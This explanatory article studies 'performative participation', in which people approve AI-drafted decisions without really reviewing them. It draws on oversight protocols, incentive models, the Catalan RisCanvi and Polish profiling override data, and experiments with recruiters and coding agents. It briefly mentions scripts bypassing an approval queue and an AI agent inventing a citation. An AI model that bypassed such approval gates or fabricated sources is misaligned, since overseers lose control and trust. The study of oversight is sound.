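# Performative participation: when people in the loop complete the steps without doing the thinking

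## What is performative participation?

Performative participation means completing the human steps in a workflow without doing the thinking those steps are meant to ensure. It occurs where software, today usually an AI system, prepares a decision or a piece of work that a person must approve, add to or sign before it takes effect. Organisations add this step to guard against the software's errors, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The safeguard depends on the person's judgement, but the workflow mostly records clicks and text.

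Suppose a caseworker works in a city office that pays hardship grants, where an AI system reads each application and drafts a decision. One draft refuses a family because its monthly income is over the limit. Before the letter can go out, the caseworker has to fill in a required text box headed "Constraints on this decision" and tick a line that reads "I have reviewed this draft and confirm it". She types "subject to applicable policy", as she does every time, ticks the line and opens the next application. The system has counted a one-off back payment of wages as monthly income, which she could have seen from the payslip, one click away in the file.

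The file now holds her name, the time, a constraint and a confirmation. If the draft had been right, a colleague who checked every figure could have left the same entries. Such a record gives a procedural guarantee, which is assurance that an event took place. In this case, the event is that an authorised person approved the letter, and the record doesn't establish that the approval was sound.

### Human-in-the-loop, and the steps people perform

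This kind of arrangement is usually called "human-in-the-loop", a term people use loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition, which covers any approach that keeps human input in the decision process "at some level", and objects that this is too vague to mean much. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a stricter test: a person is in the loop if and only if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. They call such a contribution a gate. A person "on the loop" can use a switch to stop or change a process that would otherwise run by itself. For example, a system that acts only after somebody approves has a gate, while one that gives somebody a short time to veto before it acts has a switch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

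From here on, "human-in-the-loop" refers only to an arrangement in which an automated process cannot continue, or its output cannot take effect, until a person acts. The point where the process waits is a checkpoint. The caseworker was fully in the loop in this sense, because the letter could not have gone out without her tick. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is, and they add that a person's causal position in the process doesn't determine how they think. Two people at identical checkpoints may differ in whether they form a judgement independently of the system or only through it.

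Checkpoints ask for several kinds of act:

- Approving or rejecting a draft, a plan or a single action. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) may ask leave before it deletes a file.
- Entering a constraint, meaning a limit that the output or the next step must respect.
- Giving a reason for accepting or overriding what the system proposed.
- Signing, which attaches a named person to the result.
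- Certifying, which asserts that something is true, often that the signer has reviewed the material.

Unlike an empty approval, an empty certificate is a false statement. If the caseworker had only clicked to approve, she would have been thoughtless, but she also ticked a line that was false.

Constraints are harder to fake convincingly than clicks, at least when someone reads them. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes how two clinicians settled the constraints on a mental-health chatbot, working through the cases and design questions independently. One rule requires the chatbot to include a recognised crisis resource whenever the severity of the case is "crisis". Another lets it name or explain a medication but forbids it to give a dose. A reader can check whether a reply breaches either rule. No decision letter could breach "subject to applicable policy", because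 the decision was already subject to policy without those words.

Who produces the decision also matters. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) distinguishes work that an AI drafts and an authorised person accepts from work that an authorised person produces with AI material present only as labelled advice. Someone can accept a draft without forming any view, whereas someone who decides with advice has to at least write something down, even if they only copy the advice.

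### What a human step presumes

A human step protects people only if the person doing it has the information that would reveal an error, pays attention to it, can recognise the error and has the power to change the outcome. Deliberation here means weighing the evidence in a case with a real possibility of deciding otherwise, and it needs all four. Reviewers need information to have any evidence to weigh, and power to have a real possibility of deciding otherwise. The caseworker could lack any of these and still fill the box and tick the line.

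If the screen had shown her the draft letter and the income total but no payslip, she could have read every word carefully and still approved the same mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an equivalent problem with AI agents, where a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the low-level commands that carry it out. The paper lists many roles a person may have, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards, each with a different view of what the system is doing.

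In the story as told, she lacked attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which users of AI agents approve one prompt after another to keep the agent working, until they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Attention is also the hardest of the conditions to observe from outside. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) presents a research workflow that thoughtfully places human gates before anyone can see the downstream results, but it has no data on how long the lead researchers spent at each gate or what they looked at. Visible activity doesn't prove that people are paying attention either, since they can scroll, open files and edit text without evaluating what is in front of them.

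Competence is a separate problem. The caseworker might open the payslip, see the back payment and not know that the rules exclude it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and what interventions are available. General expertise may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts also over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. In a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humanwashing*, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, but gained from the combination where the AI did not outperform the people. One plausible reading is that a reviewer who is weaker at the task than the system adds little by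 checking it, though those studies measured joint performance, not how well people caught errors.

Finally, she might spot the mistake but be unable to fix it, because "reject" sends back the same draft or the letter has already gone. When an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls this notification rather than control. A reviewer can also lack power that everyone believes she has. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, audited an approval queue in her own system, built to reserve certain decisions for people, and found that missing components let scripts bypass it. *LERA* (2026) argues that human judgement governs a system only if it comes before execution and nothing can bypass it. That is right about power, but the caseworker's checkpoint met both conditions, since the letter waited for her and nothing could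 send it without her.

Research on oversight already uses a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, holds that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the power to change the outcome, and epistemic access is roughly information. Attention depends on both self-control (she can direct her own conduct) and fitting intentions (she is willing to make the effort), and competence is not a separate item. Listing intentions separately is useful because a reviewer who cannot pay attention needs different help from one who sees no point in it. Jarmak turns the conditions into questions about a running gate and notes what follows when each one fails. Without causal power, for instance, the overseer's click records assent but does not control what happens.

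### Related terms

"Performative participation" is not a settled technical term, and no widely cited paper appears to have introduced it in this sense. "Performative" has its everyday meaning, "done for show". It need not imply bad faith, and many people who review this way would sincerely say they had reviewed the work. *Procedural Collapse* (2026), on writing with AI, goes further and blames disengagement on the interaction, not the user, because a complete draft takes so much effort to evaluate that people engage with it only shallowly.

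The closest established word is rubber-stamping, which means approving as a matter of routine. It fits the caseworker's tick well but her constraint less well, since she supplied words of her own. Performative participation is broader and covers empty reasons, constraints and certificates as well as empty approvals. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux in holding that a gate passed as a matter of routine supplies no oversight. This is partly a matter of definition, because Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for a corrective role outside the main process. They allow one person to hold both that role and a role in the main process, so an approver can also oversee if she is prepared and able to intervene. What matters in practice is effective oversight, meaning review that finds and corrects the errors it is there to catch.

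Performative participation describes what people do, while nominal oversight mainly describes an arrangement in which someone has the title of overseer but not the means to do the job. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design of this kind creates an illusion of control, in which people hold the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Jarmak uses a related phrase, "compliance theater", for a control that visibly satisfies the policy but leaves the risk unchanged. Approval fatigue is one way a reviewer who began by reading carefully can end up performing. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a similar problem among people who design tasks for workers handling content for AI development. Under pressure for speed, their warnings to those workers about the risks often became symbolic rather than substantive, which the paper calls "performative risk disclosure".

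### Honest mistakes

A reviewer can deliberate properly and still be wrong. In the user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), one participant who classified an incorrect result as correct wrote of being able to see the relevant information for confirming the decision. Another said the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion that came to mind. These people had looked at evidence and reasoned from it, which is very different from typing a stock phrase. The paper still counts such cases as overreliance, so the distinction between mistaken judgment and performative participation is not perfectly clear. Because attentive people also miss hard errors, a reviewer's catch rate, the share of actual errors that she stops, cannot by itself show whether she was thinking.

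### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Mitchell and colleagues list it among several biases that hamper oversight. Another is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that such effects can arise even when a person still has formal authority.

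Automation bias is a mental tendency and only one of several causes of performative participation, which is a behaviour. A caseworker who thoroughly distrusts the system might still tick every line because she has sixty files to close by five o'clock or has learned that rejections come back unchanged. The bias can also affect real deliberation, as when a reviewer reads the whole file but gives the system's draft more weight than it deserves.

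The condition is older than AI. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about it in 1983, in "Ironies of Automation". In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation degrade, which leaves the operator least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Baum and Laux add that automation changes the human role without removing it, and that the remaining work is often more demanding, for a person who now has less practice. By this argument, a good system gradually weakens the attention and competence that a checkpoint relies on. A caseworker who used to work out incomes herself would recognise a back payment on sight, but she may not after two years of confirming totals.

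Two recent papers argue that this drift is likely, but neither measures it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that decision support often automates the decision process by accident, and the decision-maker risks becoming a passive supervisor. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* raises the same concern about doctors who finalise AI-drafted notes, and suggests that the software prompt them to confirm or refine the key assessments instead of filling these in.

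### Sensible delegation

A person who lets an AI system sort newsletters without checking each one is making a reasonable choice about where to focus. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, argues against having clinicians review every reply. It says that as systems become more accurate, the reviewer's job becomes watching for rare errors, which people are particularly bad at. It proposes directing human attention to the cases most likely to need it, and having clinicians investigate flagged concerns and improve the monitoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise reserves individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about a vulnerable person.

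Delegating decisions to a system becomes performative participation when someone claims a review that did not happen. If the grants office openly decided to send out awards under fifty pounds unread, and checked a sample each month, nobody would be pretending. The caseworker's tick does make a false claim of review, and the family, her manager and perhaps a court will rely on it. A low override rate, meaning that the reviewer rejects or changes few of the system's recommendations, does not by itself show that participation is performative, because the drafts may be good.

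### Public consultation

In the literature on AI governance, "participation" can also mean involving affected communities in decisions about a system. The word is contested there too, and *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points to long-standing distinctions between symbolic inclusion and shared power. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* criticises the symbolic kind as "performative engagement" and "participation-washing", and Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* compares some ethics initiatives to security theatre.

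In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined twenty-two documents from three public-sector AI deployments in the United States. They found that Project Green Light, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, had a fully documented participation process that changed nothing. They argue that institutions record input in forms they can process, such as attendance counts and coded feedback, and that these forms filter out the demands that would constrain the institutions most, including the demand not to deploy the system at all.

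In both senses of the word, the record can be complete even when the participation had no substance. But residents at a public hearing have usually thought hard about the matter and lack the power to decide it, while the caseworker could have stopped the letter but did not think about it. The two cases overlap only when a reviewer has no real power either.

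## Why can a protocol enforce a step but not the thinking behind it?

The grants office could make its software much stricter without changing anything the caseworker did. It could let only staff with authority over refusals release a refusal letter, and guarantee that the letter sent is the one she saw on her screen and that she approved it under the rules in force that day. These checks are useful, but she would still pass all of them with the phrase "subject to applicable policy".

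Three designs from 2026 show how far checks of this kind can go. Each comes with a plain statement of where its assurance stops.

### What software can verify

A protocol is a set of rules about which messages participants must exchange, and in what order, for work to go ahead. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose one as an open standard for work that people share with AI agents. Every action, such as assigning a task or approving a draft, goes as a structured message to a service called the Coordinator. The Coordinator checks that the message is well formed, that the sender belongs to the workspace and has authority for the action, that the message is not a replay of an old one, and that the action fits the workspace's policy. It also verifies digital signatures if the workspace uses them. It changes the state of the task only after these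 checks pass, and in the same operation it adds an entry to a log that allows additions but no deletions. Each entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, of the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

CHAP records more about an edit than about an approval. If a reviewer changes a draft, the log keeps the change and her reason. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer softens a reply about a damaged order because the wording was too procedural for an eight-year customer with repeated problems. A supervisor could read that entry and judge whether her reason was sound. A plain approval gives the supervisor little more than a name, a time and a pointer to the draft.

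Shahid and colleagues list "a human who approves without reading the artefact" among the threats that CHAP does not defend against. They group this with an AI agent that invents a citation, because in both cases a participant sends a correctly formed message whose content is false. They leave organisations and regulators to decide whether the log satisfies any legal standard, and warn against treating reviewers' edits as the truth, since reviewers may be rushed or biased.

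In CHAP, unread approvals could help a poor AI agent qualify for less review. The protocol has three modes for an agent. In "shadow" mode the system records the agent's output but delivers none of it, in "trial" mode people review every result, and in "production" mode a policy decides which results they review. The paper's sample test for promoting an agent requires reviewers' override and rejection rates to stay under a limit, and reviewers who approve everything unread would keep both rates near zero. The test also requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations and a human sign-off. Those conditions would stop some bad agents if somebody notices the incidents.

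*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) deals with a gap between approval and action. When a programmer approved a change to shared code and merged it herself, one login typically covered both steps. Now an AI agent may hold the login that performs the merge while a person reviews the change somewhere else, so the merge can go ahead without the reviewer. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't help much, because it doesn't show which version she approved or under which policy.

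Their design gives the login to a small piece of software, the adapter, which carries out the irreversible action only if a stored approval meets four conditions:

- The approval covers the route that the workflow actually took to reach this action.
- The decision rests on the policy version and the state of the records that the workflow fixed at the start.
- The item about to go out is identical to the item approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
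- If the system is reusing an earlier decision or applying an automatic rule, the reuse or the rule is valid for this case.

The tests so far concern the protocol's mechanics. A program that checks whether a workflow plan has the right approval steps made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, some of which had a step that was missing or of the wrong type. Replaying 252,386 stored items from public code-review, translation and writing data reproduced the recorded hash every time. The team did not compare the design with an approval system in daily use.

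The log in this design also keeps the exact evidence shown on the reviewer's screen, which would be valuable in a dispute a year later. However, it doesn't show whether the reviewer read that evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their checks do not establish that the reviewer decided correctly. If a later case matches an earlier one on every point the system compares, the earlier approval can authorise it, and the adapter treats the new record as if someone had just reviewed the case. A mistake approved once without reading the evidence could therefore be repeated in every matching case.

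*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* is the most explicit about what a human step guarantees. It gives each unit of engineering work its own guarantee, and these guarantees cover different things. Suppose an AI system writes a program that generates the shape of a wing spar, and a deterministic checker tests the geometry. The guarantee is that any shape the checker admits meets the approved specification, as long as the checker is sound. A calibrated statistical gate guarantees a limit on the error rate among admitted items from a stated population. When an authorised person accepts an AI draft, the guarantee is that nobody released the draft without that person's recorded acceptance, and that the AI's contributions are identifiable.

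The paper calls this last guarantee procedural and makes no claim about how likely the released work is to be correct. It also does not calculate whether such a step does better or worse than the process it replaced, partly because nothing in the record limits the human reviewer's error rate. The framework does require a recorded rationale and a note of the evidence consulted, but a person can supply both without having weighed anything.

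### Identical records

All three designs stop at the same place, for a reason that better engineering cannot remove:

1. A protocol can act only on the events that reach it, such as a click, a signature, some text or a time.
2. A careful reviewer and a careless one can produce the same events.
3. A rule that uses only those events gives the same verdict whenever the events are the same.
4. So no such rule can pass every careful review and block every careless one.

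The argument depends mostly on the second step, which requires only that the two reviewers' records can be the same. In ordinary work they often will be, because most drafts are sound and both reviewers approve them. Stronger signatures give better evidence of who did what and when, but they don't show which reviewer thought about the draft. Logging more events helps only if careless reviewers don't produce the extra events too, and anyone can open a payslip without reading it.

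This argument is about rules that use only the recorded events. Somebody who re-examines the case, or who knows from another source which drafts were wrong, has information that the record lacks. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* gives an example of how much evidence a numerical claim requires. For a gate whose rule is fixed in advance, 299 independent admitted items with no errors would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%. Someone has to establish by a trusted method that each of the 299 was right, and an approval log does not contain that information.

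The record is still useful. The family whose grant was refused can use it to find out who approved the letter, on what evidence and under which rules, which gives them a reasonable start to an appeal.

### Questions only a reader could answer

Instead of a tick and a free-text box, an office could ask for something that only a person who had read the file would know. Before releasing a refusal, the caseworker might have to answer, "What is the gross pay on the latest payslip, and does it include any one-off payment?" To answer honestly, she would have to open the payslip, where she would very probably find the back payment. For this one fact, the record would then differ depending on whether she had read the file. This is a good reply to the argument, and a well-chosen question is better than a tick.

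A required step covers only what its designer foresaw, though. If the next wrong refusal counts a child's savings as the parents' income, the payslip question will not expose the mistake. *Guarded Commits* describes a translation system in which one rule let short, low-risk passages of machine translation skip human review if they passed checks on glossary terms, length and structure. When the team replayed past work, the rule's outcome differed from the human editors' recorded decision in roughly 63% of the passages it let through. These differences are not necessarily errors, since editors also polish acceptable sentences. A keyword search could classify only about 14% of all the disagreements that arose when the system skipped review, but those involved clumsy phrasing, word order and specialist vocabulary, which the checks did not cover.

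A question can also narrow a reviewer's attention. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* warns that if an organisation directs its reviewer only to what formal checks leave open, nobody examines a requirement that falls between the checks and the reviewer's assignment. A caseworker who knows that the form has a question about the payslip may read the payslip and little else.

She could also answer without reading the file, by copying a colleague's answer or by giving the file to an AI system and asking it to fill in the box. The office could then receive a specific, correct answer from someone who hadn't thought about the case. If the same AI system had drafted the refusal, its answer might well repeat the original mistake.

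Marking the answers is also awkward. If the software already has the right answer and can reject a wrong one, the office could often compare that answer with the draft automatically and spare her the question. If the software does not have the answer, it can check little more than whether the box contains text, so stock text passes. A question with a known answer can still test attention, because a correct response shows that someone, or something, looked at the payslip. But whether the family should have the grant is a matter of judgement, and the software has no right answer to compare with hers.

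### What careful reading costs the reviewer

Careless review can go unnoticed, but that doesn't mean anyone would choose it. Economists call effort that an employer cannot observe "hidden action." The employer can reward or punish only what it sees, while the employee bears the whole burden of the effort. An example with hypothetical numbers shows how far their interests can diverge.

Suppose one case in 100 is faulty. Careful reading takes three minutes and catches 80% of faults, while skimming takes ten seconds and catches 10%. If the office traces a missed fault to the reviewer, which happens half the time, she spends 60 minutes on explanations and rework. She therefore loses an average of 30 minutes for each fault she misses, while the organisation loses 6,000 minutes (100 hours) of staff time.

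| | Careful reading | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per case | 3 minutes | 0.17 minutes |
| Faults missed per 1,000 cases | 2 | 9 |
| Reviewer's expected penalty per case | 0.06 minutes | 0.27 minutes |
| Reviewer's total cost per case | 3.06 minutes | 0.44 minutes |
| Organisation's expected loss per case | 12 minutes | 54 minutes |

Careful reading therefore saves the reviewer 0.21 minutes a case in penalties but takes her an extra 2.83 minutes, more than thirteen times as much. The same careful reading is worth 42 minutes a case to the organisation, so it would accept the extra time. But it cannot secure careful reading through the protocol, because nearly every case ends in the same approval whether or not she reads carefully.

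If the office then makes a comment compulsory, she can paste a stock sentence in a few seconds however she has read the case, so skimming still saves her as much time as before. If careful reviewers write real comments while skimmers paste, the new field makes skimming save even more time.

Better tracing would not help enough either. Even if the office traced every missed fault, the reviewer's gain from careful reading would only double, to 0.42 minutes. At the current tracing rate, the penalty for a traced fault would have to rise from one hour to about thirteen and a half before careful reading was worth her time. Planted errors, which are faults the office puts into the work on purpose, have a much larger effect. The office knows where they are and can always trace a miss, so careful reading is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 minutes to the reviewer on a case that contains one. Planting errors in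 roughly 6% of cases would be enough to change her choice.

Counting rejections is a slow way to find out how carefully someone reads. On the same figures, and assuming neither reviewer ever rejects a sound draft, a careful reviewer has a 45% chance of approving 100 cases in a row and a skimmer has a 90% chance. A run of 100 approvals is therefore only weak evidence that the reviewer was skimming.

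This model leaves out conscience. On these figures, a reviewer would read carefully if she cared even a sixteenth as much about the organisation's loss as about her own time, and someone who cares about the families behind the files may mind that loss far more than that. The calculation describes what the incentives favour but doesn't predict what any particular person will do.

### When some of the work is measured, and when the AI improves

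Organisations usually measure something about their reviewers, such as the number of cases they close. In the example, a caseworker who skims can deal with eighteen cases in the time it takes to read one. If her bonus depends on closed cases, she earns more by putting less effort into reading, which nobody measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the classic analysis of this problem in 1991. They showed that when a job combines measured and unmeasured tasks, strong rewards for the measured ones can leave the employer worse off than flat pay would.

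A more accurate AI system also weakens the incentive to read carefully. If one case in 1,000 had a faulty draft instead of one in 100, careful reading would save the reviewer only 0.021 minutes per case but would still take her 2.83 minutes.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) formally model this effect in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A person and an AI system each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The AI succeeds with probability *E*, its reliability, and the person succeeds with probability *e*, which she can raise by working harder. When the AI has the final say, her search matters only if the AI fails, so she raises *e* until further effort would outweigh her expected gain. That gain is (1 − *E*)*b* per unit of *e*, where *b* is her benefit from her favourite project. When she has the final say, it is (1 − *Eβ*)*b*, where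 *β*, between 0 and 1, measures how good the AI's choice is for her compared with her own.

She works at least as hard when she has the final say as when she doesn't, which is one argument for a checkpoint that really lets her decide. In both cases, though, her effort falls as *E* rises, because she can rely on the AI if her own search fails.

This can leave an organisation better off with a worse AI, or with none. In a simple version of the model, the person and the organisation want the same thing, and she minds effort so little that she always finds the right project when working alone. If she has an AI that succeeds half the time, she cuts her own effort until she also succeeds half the time. At least one of them then finds the project in 75% of cases, compared with 100% without the AI. In this version, only a perfect AI would bring the success rate back to 100%.

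That result depends heavily on how people respond. Athey and colleagues show that a more reliable AI is always worth having if people cut their effort only slightly, or if their aims are far enough from the organisation's. Their model is about searching for good projects rather than checking a finished draft, but the incentive is much the same, because people gain less from looking for themselves when the system is usually right.

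### The recruiter experiment

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing platform. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included maths scores, so he knew the right answer in every case. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

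He assigned the recruiters at random to one of four groups. One had no AI, and the others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. He told the recruiters in the instructions how accurate their tool was. They assessed four applications unaided and then eight with the tool, with feedback after each of these. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they assessed without feedback. He left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The platform recorded how long the recruiters spent on each application and how often they clicked to reveal parts of it.

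| Tool | Followed the tool | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

The figures for the groups with a tool are estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters. The clearest result is that recruiters with the weaker tool spent about eleven seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed their tool much less often.

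The results on accuracy are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differ by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Compared with having no AI, the weaker tool raised the average score by 0.29 points and the better tool raised it by 0.08. The difference between the tools is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). The number of clicks barely differed. Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker tool's benefit to experienced recruiters, but the differences between the experience groups are small compared with their margins of error.

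The title also fits the data less well than it seems to. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool. The two groups with tools differed because recruiters with the weaker tool took longer, perhaps to sort out cases where they disagreed with it. So the experiment does not show that a good tool made people read less than they would have without one.

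Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same table. The better tool alone would have been right 85% of the time, about eleven points more often than the recruiters who used it. He concludes that people should not be involved in simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notices that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, whereas the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some", and nobody can tell which difference the recruiters responded to. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. That seems right. The experiment is decent evidence that people spend more time on a case when they believe their tool is weaker, but poor evidence that the extra time improved their decisions.

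## How can anyone tell whether a review was real?

Organisations that want to know whether their reviewers are reading usually start with the approval rate or the override rate, because the software already records them. These rates show how often a reviewer says no, but not whether she said no to the right cases.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 10,000 requests, of which 100 are bad. One rejects 300 at random and stops about three of the bad ones. The other reads the requests, also rejects 300, and stops 80 of the bad ones.

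| | Rejects at random | Reads the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad requests stopped | 3 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Catch rate | 3% | 80% |
| Good requests rejected | 297 of 9,900 | 220 of 9,900 |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 2.2% |

To judge a reviewer, a manager needs both the catch rate, which is the share of bad requests she rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good requests she rejects. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. The random reviewer's two rates are equal, because she is as likely to reject a good request as a bad one. The other reviewer's rates are about 78 percentage points apart, which is good evidence that she can tell bad requests from good ones.

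An override rate can put an upper limit on the share of wrong drafts a reviewer corrected. If 10% of drafts are wrong and she changes 3%, she has corrected at most 30% of the wrong drafts. Calculating this limit requires knowing from another source how many drafts were wrong.

### Two public systems with few overrides

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will, for example, reoffend or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff interview the prisoner and enter risk factors, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. About a hundred staff, called validators, decide whether to accept the rating. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, a senior official in the justice department, says the validators' decision matches the program's "in 95% of cases,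 if not more". The magazine Telos, quoting the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, reports that prison professionals went against the program in 3.2% of 89,638 uses. Neither source reports how many of these changes raised the risk level and how many lowered it.

Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offense* concludes that validators seem to accept the program's rating by default in most cases. That may be true, but validators who looked carefully at each case should also agree with the program often, because they work from the same risk factors.

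Dribia Data Research's audit, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), gives a better idea of how many ratings needed correcting. It compared RisCanvi's ratings with what prisoners later did. On the full 43-factor form, RisCanvi gave a high rating to 28% of the prisoners who reoffended violently after release and to 10% of those who did not. About 7% of the released prisoners in the data reoffended violently. At those rates, 1,000 assessments would include about 49 violent reoffenders rated medium or low and 93 other prisoners rated high. If validators changed 3.2% of the ratings, they could have corrected at most 32 of these 142, or less than a quarter.

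This estimate is rough, partly because the override figure covers every type of risk, not only violent reoffending. It also depends on what counts as a mistake. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 official report that treated medium ratings as warnings too. By that standard, the tool flagged 77% of reoffenders, but also 43% of those who did not reoffend. More importantly, a prisoner may reoffend even if nothing in the file could have warned anyone. The estimate gives an upper limit on what the overrides can have achieved, but it doesn't show how carefully the validators read.

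In 2014, Poland's employment offices introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Nobody can say whether that was too few without knowing how many profiles were wrong.

An override rate can also miss disagreement. The Polish clerks asked the questions and entered the answers, so a clerk who expected an unsuitable profile could in principle change an answer to get the one she wanted. Her disagreement would then appear in the statistics as agreement. Prison staff who enter risk factors into RisCanvi could do the same.

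### A coding experiment with hidden defects

Researchers can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting the errors themselves. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with people supervising an AI coding agent.

They first interviewed twelve regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without much checking. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever had failed. Another said they had been working this way until the AI cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it".

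In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. They had to run automatic checks and get a pass before handing over the code. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Each person met three situations, twice each:

- The agent wrote correct code, which passed the checks.
- The agent wrote code with a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks.
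- The agent wrote code with a visible failure, so that the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

The order varied between participants. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguished three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how the participant rates, from 1 to 5, her confidence in the solution and the thoroughness of her checking. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly does to test the agent's work, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running her own examples. Effective oversight is whether she finds and fixes the defect.

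One task shows how checks can differ in what they catch. The agent had to write a function to calculate what each gym member owed from their charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might miss this error, and so might a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it immediately, because the total should be zero.

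The team had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects, and traced how far each participant got:

| Stage reached | All 71 tasks | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
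| Fixed it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants fixed two further defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code directly.

The most common failure was doing an extra check that wasn't relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for, or did something similarly general. In five more, they tested a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A log that counted extra checks would show additional review in 92% of these tasks, although participants fixed only 39% of the defects.

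Some of this looks like performative participation, particularly when someone asked the agent to check itself and accepted the answer. One participant ran the tests and the compulsory check, and assumed the solution was correct when both passed. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same shortcut among experienced developers. But the participants who tested the wrong risk or misread their results had tried to evaluate the code. Self-rated skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

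The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed after they saw their first-round results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

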